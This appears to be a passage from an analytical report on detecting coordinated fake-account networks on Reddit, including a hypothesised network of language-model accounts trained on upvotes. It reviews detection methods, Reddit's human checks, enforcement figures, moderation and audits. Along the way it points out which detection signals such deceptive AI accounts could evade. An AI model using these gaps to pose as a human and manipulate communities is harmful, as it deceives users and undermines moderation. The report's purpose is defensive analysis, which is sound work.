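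Small networks are much harder to find. Iannucci and colleagues calculated the weakest signal that a search could detect, even with unlimited computing power. For small groups it is roughly proportional to:

√(ln(n ÷ k) ÷ (k − 1))

Here n is the number of accounts in the community and k is the number in the network. In a community of 10,000, the signal between each pair of accounts would have to be about 2.7 times as strong to reveal a network of ten as to reveal a network of fifty. The formula treats pairs as independent and all members of the network as alike, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests that this kind of search is less likely to catch an operator with a few well-liked accounts than one with hundreds.

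The largest networks discovered are often crude. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) found 734,173 coordinated accounts in Japanese-language discussions on X, mostly used for advertising. Most of the reactions to their posts came from inside the network, and X had suspended 97% of the accounts by the time the researchers checked. Like Meta's reports, this finding gives little indication of how many careful networks escape detection.

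### TrollMagnifier on Reddit

TrollMagnifier started from the 335 Russian accounts and looked for others that behaved like them. Saeed and colleagues collected 53,763 accounts that had commented on a post by one of the Russian accounts or submitted a post with the same title. They then trained a program on nine features, including the account's age, how much it posted, and how often it replied to known Russian accounts or joined the same threads. None of the features measured writing style. The program flagged 1,248 more accounts.

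In tests with equal numbers of Russian and ordinary accounts, the program was right about 98% of the time. Its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of ordinary accounts. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 1,200 of the 53,763 accounts, nearly as many as it flagged in total.

Saeed and colleagues looked for other evidence and found at least one suspicious sign for 824 of the flagged accounts, or 66%. Some signs were weak, such as using any of ten words common in the Russian posts, including "people", "money" and "news". Without that test, at most 668 accounts, or 54%, had a suspicious sign. Most of these had deleted something they had posted, been suspended by Reddit or been deleted by the user. Only 66 shared a creation date with known Russian accounts, which is a better clue because operators often create accounts in batches. Without the same figures for unflagged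 accounts, it's hard to tell how unusual these signs were.

The flagged accounts' activity also rose and fell with that of the known accounts. This isn't fully independent evidence of coordination, because TrollMagnifier had chosen accounts partly for joining the same threads, and people in the same thread post at similar times. TrollMagnifier probably found some real members of the campaign, but the evidence doesn't show how many.

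The flagged accounts' comments had an average score of 5.7, compared with 4.8 for other accounts in the data. If most of the flagged accounts were Russian, they won slightly more approval than ordinary users, and did so without a language model.

TrollMagnifier must be trained on known fake accounts, so it can only extend an existing investigation. It also relies on fake accounts appearing in the same threads. The Russian accounts did so when they staged arguments with one another to draw in real users, but accounts trained to win votes would not need to.

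### Could a shared reward model connect the accounts?

A network that used one reward model might leave a pattern in its behaviour as well as its writing. Suppose fifty accounts use the same model to choose which posts to answer. If the model has learned from old votes that early comments on rising posts do well, many of the accounts may repeatedly comment on the same posts soon after those posts appear. When the operator retrains the model, all fifty accounts may change their habits in the same week.

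No published study appears to have tested this conjecture. The closest evidence comes from Ariyarathne and colleagues, who found that accounts in the same campaign changed their behaviour in similar ways, while different campaigns changed differently. But their data don't link those similarities to a reward model, and shared instructions from a manager could have the same effect. The pattern might also disappear if the accounts worked in different subreddits. Real users who want karma also hurry to rising posts, so an investigator would have to show that the accounts' choices matched one another more closely than those users' choices do.

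### Combining signals

A second signal can help a lot even if it is much less accurate than the first. In the earlier base-rate example, 9,000 of the 18,900 accounts the detector flagged were fake, or about 48%. Suppose a second signal, such as an abrupt change after years of silence, appears in 50% of fake accounts and 5% of real ones. If it is independent of the first, it will appear in 4,500 of the flagged fakes and 495 of the flagged real accounts. About 90% of the accounts with both signals will be fake.

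In general, a second signal multiplies the odds that an account is fake by how much likelier the signal is in fake accounts than in real ones:

(48 ÷ 52) × 10 = 9.2, or about 90%

A platform that required both signals would have more certainty, but it would miss the half of the flagged fakes that don't show the second signal.

Real signals are seldom independent. Suppose the first detector looks for machine-like text and the second signal is a new account. People who have just joined an English-language site may use a chatbot to translate, and so show both signals. If 25% of the real accounts that the first detector flagged are new, rather than 5%, then 2,475 real accounts will have both signals, and only about 65% of the accounts with both will be fake.

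The same problem affects evidence of coordination. People who retweet the same posts also tend to use the same hashtags, so counting both as separate evidence exaggerates the case against them. Silva and colleagues multiply the results for different kinds of action and warn that the product is not a true probability. The product can still help rank accounts for review.

Iannucci and colleagues calculate that, in theory, each of M equally strong and independent signals can be weaker by a factor of √M than a single signal would need to be, so using four signals would halve the strength needed in each.

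### Why detectors fail on new bots

Like text classifiers, these detectors do best on the kind of bot they were trained on, which published accuracy often hides. TRACE-Bot's developers randomly split each dataset, so the test accounts came from the same botnet as the training accounts. A detector can do well on such a test by learning one operator's habits, such as frequent use of cryptocurrency slogans, that the next operator won't share.

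When reviewers label accounts by eye, as they did for Katyal's data, they probably label the most convincing bots as human. A detector trained on those labels learns to miss the same bots, and a test scored against those labels counts each miss as a correct answer.

Several older detectors did badly on the language-model bots in BotSim-24. In the TRACE-Bot tests, LMBot's accuracy was 90% on fox8 but 49% on BotSim-24, and SEBot's was 93% and 60%. *TeleTwin* also notes that detectors trained on traditional datasets lose accuracy on this botnet. These results suggest that detectors could also do badly on Reddit, but they don't measure how well detectors would do there, because simulated bots may differ from real ones.

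Coordination methods have the same weakness. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested one that looks for accounts retweeting the same posts. It scored 0.99 on fox8 but averaged 0.53 across 32 real influence operations. Half of the accounts in those tests were fake, so flagging every account would have scored 0.67.

Their own method, which compares how accounts change, averaged 0.88 and reached 0.97 on an operation called Iran 6, which is also the name of the operation on which Silva and colleagues' method failed. But their method learned from other labelled accounts in the same operation, and an investigator facing a new network has no such examples. A fairer test would train a detector on some operations and try it on later ones run by different people.

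### What only the platform can see

Only Reddit can see individual votes and the devices and internet addresses that accounts use. Saeed and colleagues describe earlier systems that found fake accounts by grouping those that shared internet addresses or repeatedly acted at the same times.

Honest people can also come under suspicion because they share a device or internet address. Students in one hall of residence may share an address, post at the same hours and read the same university subreddit, and a couple may share a laptop. Reddit has more reason to be suspicious if fifty accounts share a device and are active in the same obscure threads.

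Platforms can analyse individual votes in the same way as shared links. Thousands of strangers upvote the day's most popular post, so two accounts both upvoting it is almost no evidence that they are connected. If the same twenty accounts upvote thirty little-read comments within minutes of each being posted, it is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the accounts could belong to a group of friends.

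Votes would be less useful for detecting the hypothesised network, because its purpose is to win approval from real users. The better the training worked, the less its accounts would need to upvote one another. The operator would still have to log in to all of them, so login data could still help link the accounts.

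## What platforms do about suspected fake accounts

Reddit uses records that only it can see to remove accounts and cancel votes. Since March 2026 it has also asked some users to prove that they are human. These measures mainly target accounts that are automated, post in bulk or trade votes. Reddit would have less evidence to act on if a network's comments earned genuine upvotes.

### Who has to prove they are human

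Reddit (2026) announced the rules on 25 March in a post by its chief executive, Steve Huffman, called "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Most users should never face a check. If an account appears to be run by software, Reddit may ask for proof that a person is behind it and may restrict the account if it fails. Posting speed is one possible trigger, according to Novaknown's critical commentary *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

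Huffman's post discusses three kinds of proof:

| Method | What it can show | Drawback, according to Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey, a login credential that the owner unlocks on a phone or computer | A human probably did something | It can't show that two accounts belong to different people |
| Outside biometric service, such as World ID | The account belongs to a unique person | None specified, beyond a general remark that every method has trade-offs |
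| Government ID, checked by an outside company | The person holds an official document | It is the least secure and least private method, so Reddit uses it only where the law requires |

Reddit planned to start checking that some accounts are human with passkeys and Face ID, and was still considering World ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

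The drawback of passkeys matters a great deal for fake account networks, because one operator could truthfully confirm that a human was behind each of fifty accounts.

Reddit has also decided not to restrict AI-assisted writing sitewide, though each subreddit can set its own rules. Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed the human check, which is probably right, since a researcher reviewed every comment. But Reddit did ban 21 of the 34 accounts, contrary to Novaknown's claim that nobody caught them.

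Other rules would still forbid a network like the one in the hypothesis. Reddit later clarified that a single automated account may post if it is labeled, but that nobody may use scripts or AI to create dozens or hundreds of accounts.

Developers get the "[App]" label for permitted bots by registering their software. The label began to appear on account profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). An operator who wants to deceive people has no reason to register. Huffman tells users in his post to assume that anyone without a label is human, so the labels could make users less suspicious of unlabelled bots.

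Since 1 July 2019, California law has forbidden people to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The duty to disclose the bot falls on whoever uses it, not on the platform.

### The July 2026 enforcement figures

In July 2026 Reddit published results for its automated systems, which now use language models to look for subtle signs of coordination. The systems also examine an account as soon as someone creates it. Training on upvotes can't help an account at that stage, because it has no posts or comments yet.

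Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) lists the main results:

| Reported result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| 23 million spam views blocked a day | How much spam people still saw |
| About 25,000 posts and comments caught a day | How many the systems missed, and how many of those caught were legitimate |
| Nearly 2 million fake votes cancelled a day | What share of all fake votes this was |
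| 20% less exposure to spam from January to March 2026 | How Reddit measured the spam it had failed to block |

Published accounts differ on two of these figures. Engadget says exposure fell by 20% compared with the previous three months, while The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the comparison was with a year earlier. In June, Huffman had put the number of blocked views at "up to" 23 million, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026), wording that suggests a maximum rather than an average. Reddit also has to estimate how many people would have seen each blocked item, since those views never happened.

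Reddit's users created 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or about 12 million a day, so the 25,000 that the systems caught each day were roughly one in 480. That could mean spam is rare or that the systems miss most of it.

The fall in exposure is just as hard to interpret. Suppose users saw 1,000 spam comments in one quarter, and Reddit later recognised 400 of them. In the next quarter, they saw 320 that Reddit recognised and 700 that it didn't. Measured exposure would have fallen by 20%, while real exposure rose by 2%. Reddit says it caught more spam because its tools improved, and that spam overall did not increase meaningfully, but it would need an estimate of undetected spam to be sure.

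A 2018 case gives a rare indication of how much routine enforcement can miss. Reddit banned 944 accounts it linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Before Reddit's investigation began, ordinary moderation had already removed 145 (51%) of the 282 accounts that had earned any karma, Novaknown reports. Those moderation systems are long out of date, and nobody knows how many accounts the investigation missed. Since Reddit could publish this figure in 2018, it could publish similar ones for later networks, but Novaknown found no report of it removing an influence operation between 2024 and 2026. Reddit may have removed some without announcing it.

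Reddit also says it removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day for spam and harmful automation, but it doesn't say how many belong to real people. If 1% of these removals were mistakes, that would be 1,000 accounts a day. Figures on successful appeals would help estimate the number of mistakes, though they wouldn't count people who gave up and left.

None of these figures separates AI-written spam from other spam, or text by vote-trained models from text by ordinary chatbots. A network that Reddit never recognised as fake would appear in them only as normal activity.

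### Cancelling fake votes

When Reddit cancels votes from fake accounts, it removes the approval that an operator bought or gave itself. Suppose a comment has 12 upvotes from the operator's other accounts and 90 from readers who liked it and believed its author was real. Cancelling the fake votes leaves the 90 from readers. Those votes aren't fake, because the readers meant them, though they might have voted differently had they known who wrote the comment.

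Cancelling votes late may not undo their effect either. Glenski and Weninger found that an early upvote on a post tends to attract more. If Reddit cancels a fake vote the next day, the real votes it attracted remain.

Vote cancellation therefore works much better against vote sellers than against the hypothesised network. It could even help someone training a model, because removing fake votes makes the scores a more accurate record of what the community likes.

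Removing the account does more. It stops the operator from using the karma and can take the comments out of view.

### The work of volunteer moderators

Moderators removed more than 81 million posts and comments from July to December 2025, according to Reddit's transparency report. Automated tools, such as filters and moderation apps, handled 68.6% of these removals. People removed the other 25 million or so by hand, nearly 140,000 a day across the site. Many of these removals were unrelated to fake accounts, since moderators also remove posts that are off-topic or badly formatted.

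The Star reports that moderators made more than 52% of all removals. This probably understates their share of the work, because Reddit's total of 154 million also includes posts and comments that users deleted themselves.

Convincing fake accounts take far more of a moderator's time than obvious spam. If a moderator needs ten seconds to reject an advert for pills but five minutes to read a plausible account's history, checking 20 plausible accounts a day takes an hour and 40 minutes of unpaid work. The moderator may still not be sure afterwards which of those accounts are fake.

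Reddit has also made that check harder by letting users hide their posting history. Moderators complained in 2025 that bot farms were using the feature, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Reddit's own systems can still examine hidden histories, but other people can't check them for style drift or a sudden change of subject. One moderator suggested letting only accounts at least a year old hide their history, to make bot farming more expensive. The feature also protects honest users from strangers who search their old posts for personal details, and a one-year wait would leave newcomers without that protection.

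Because chatbots draw on Reddit, moderators' decisions also affect people who never visit the site. A recent Cornell Tech study, cited by The Star, found that user-written content can manipulate the results of AI research tools. In 404 Media's *It is trivially easy to use Reddit to manipulate AI search*, the researcher Triedman says these tools rely on the judgement of subreddit moderators and Wikipedia editors, while Reddit and Wikipedia are "increasingly under strain" from manipulation.

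Some moderators respond with restrictions that apply to all users. r/biohackers banned new posts about the treatments that companies were promoting and moved those discussions to weekly threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). Moderators then have fewer places to watch, but people with honest questions have to ask them in a crowded thread. Volunteer moderation also depends on the volunteers being independent, and one marketer told Bloomberg that some clients had benefited from moderating subreddits created for their own niche.

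Ordinary users help by reporting suspicious accounts, and Huffman says in his post that Reddit would also like to count replies accusing someone of being a bot as reports. PPC Land warns that people could use such accusations to force checks on users whose opinions they dislike. The change might also do little against accounts that readers like.

### Proof that every account has a different owner

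A stronger version of Reddit's human check would ask for proof that an account belongs to a unique person, which researchers call proof of personhood. One such system is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company known for an eye-scanning device called the Orb. In his post, Huffman says that such technology can establish uniqueness without a name, a government document or a central database, and that the internet needs something like it.

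If a site allowed one account per person, an operator would need 50 people to run 50 accounts. With a limit of three, the operator would need 17 people, and an ordinary user could keep a separate account for embarrassing medical questions. Neither limit would stop a verified person from posting text written by a model trained on upvotes, but each would make a large network harder to build.

Privacy is the most common objection. PPC Land reports that several users told Huffman they would leave if Reddit made ID checks compulsory, whatever the technical safeguards. Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian wrote that something had to be done about fake content but that he didn't know "how to sell face-scanning to redditors", as quoted in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026). Reddit is complying with an Australian law that sets a minimum age for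 social media, but has asked the country's High Court to review it, partly because the law forces adults through "intrusive and potentially insecure verification processes".

Checks also exclude people who lack the right phone or documents, or who are afraid to use them. If 10% of the 9,900 real users flagged in the earlier base-rate example couldn't or wouldn't complete a check, the site would lock out 990 of them. Checking everyone would exclude far more.

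Finally, proof of personhood doesn't show who controls an account after the check, so an operator could rent other people's identities. Renting would still raise the operator's costs and require dozens of people to know about the arrangement, and any of them might reveal it.

### Hiding scores and restricting data

If platforms hid vote counts, outsiders would have less data to train models on. Hiding them only briefly, as some subreddits already do with comment scores, wouldn't limit that data, because a trainer could collect the scores later. It might reduce herding, since early voters wouldn't know how others had voted.

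Even hiding scores permanently would remove only part of what a model can learn, because Gerard and Volkova's typicality method works without them. On average across their seven subreddits, it kept nearly two-thirds of the advantage over guessing that a model gained from training on votes. The order of comments on the page would also still show roughly which ones did well.

Readers would also lose a quick, if unreliable, sign that other people found advice sensible, such as a high score on a reply about a broken boiler. Outsiders looking for suspicious voting would lose the same information.

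Reddit has instead focused on restricting who can download its pages. In July 2026 it began requiring a login for its old website design, saying that the logged-out version was a significant source of "abusive scraping and automated traffic" (Cole K, 2026, *So Reddit has decided that plain HTML is unsafe*). In October Huffman announced that most of the site would eventually require a login. He said that most unauthorised copying happens through pages open to logged-out visitors, but gave no figures (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years*). Reddit will test the change outside the US first.

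About 59% of Reddit's daily visitors were logged out in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026). Huffman said the front page would stay open and that people arriving from search engines or shared links should still see the linked content. In *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (Marketplace, 2026), Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University and is active in r/askhistorians, objects that the login requirement puts a wall between people and will probably discourage future contributions.

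Restrictions on data access would affect new data more than old. Anyone who already has an archive of comments and scores can keep training on it, though the model would gradually become outdated as the community changes. Reddit will also keep licensing its data, under contracts that limit what buyers can do with it.

Reddit's limits on data collection may hurt outside researchers more than the operators of fake accounts. Most of the evidence about votes and fake accounts on Reddit comes from people who could collect public comments in bulk. Reddit now requires permission for this and forbids apps to keep copies of anything a user has deleted. The deletion rule protects users who regret a post, but it could also make it harder to study a fake account whose owner has deleted its history. An approved research programme could provide access, though Reddit would then decide who can examine its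 performance.

### Incentives and outside audits

Novaknown argues that Reddit has little reason to look hard for fake activity because it earns money from fake posts as well as real ones. A fake story that keeps real people reading can earn advertising money, and advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Google also reportedly pays about $60 million a year to license Reddit's content.

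Reddit says its business depends on real people. In the June post, Huffman argued that real opinions and experience matter more as AI content spreads. PPC Land points out that advertisers pay partly because they believe the conversations are genuine. Hidden marketing also competes with Reddit's own adverts, since a company that gets a free recommendation in a popular thread has less need to buy adverts.

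This answer is convincing for crude spam, which annoys readers and advertisers, but weaker for fake accounts that people like. Such accounts attract few complaints and keep discussions going, and banning a real user mistaken for one could deprive a subreddit of a popular member. Reddit would suffer if the public later discovered a large network of these accounts, but that risk is distant, while searching for them costs money now.

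Reddit lets outside firms, including Integral Ad Science, measure how well it filters out invalid ad traffic, such as clicks by bots. There appears to be no similar check for comments and votes. A 2024 case against Reddit by the investment research firm LevelFields might have revealed more about fake clicks, but a judge dismissed it because of the wording of Reddit's advertising contract, PPC Land reports. The ruling didn't settle how many clicks were fake.

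Outside auditors could estimate the share of accounts that are fake by examining a random sample. If the true share were 1%, they would need about 9,500 accounts to estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points. They would also have to classify nearly all of those accounts correctly, because wrongly labelling 1% of the real accounts as fake would roughly double the estimate.

Auditors would also need log-in and voting records, which users expect Reddit to keep private. Publishing the detection signals would help operators avoid them, so an audit might have to report error rates without explaining how each account was caught. Auditors could add test accounts of their own, so that they had some accounts they knew were fake. But unless the communities had agreed in advance, this would deceive users much as the Zurich experiment did.
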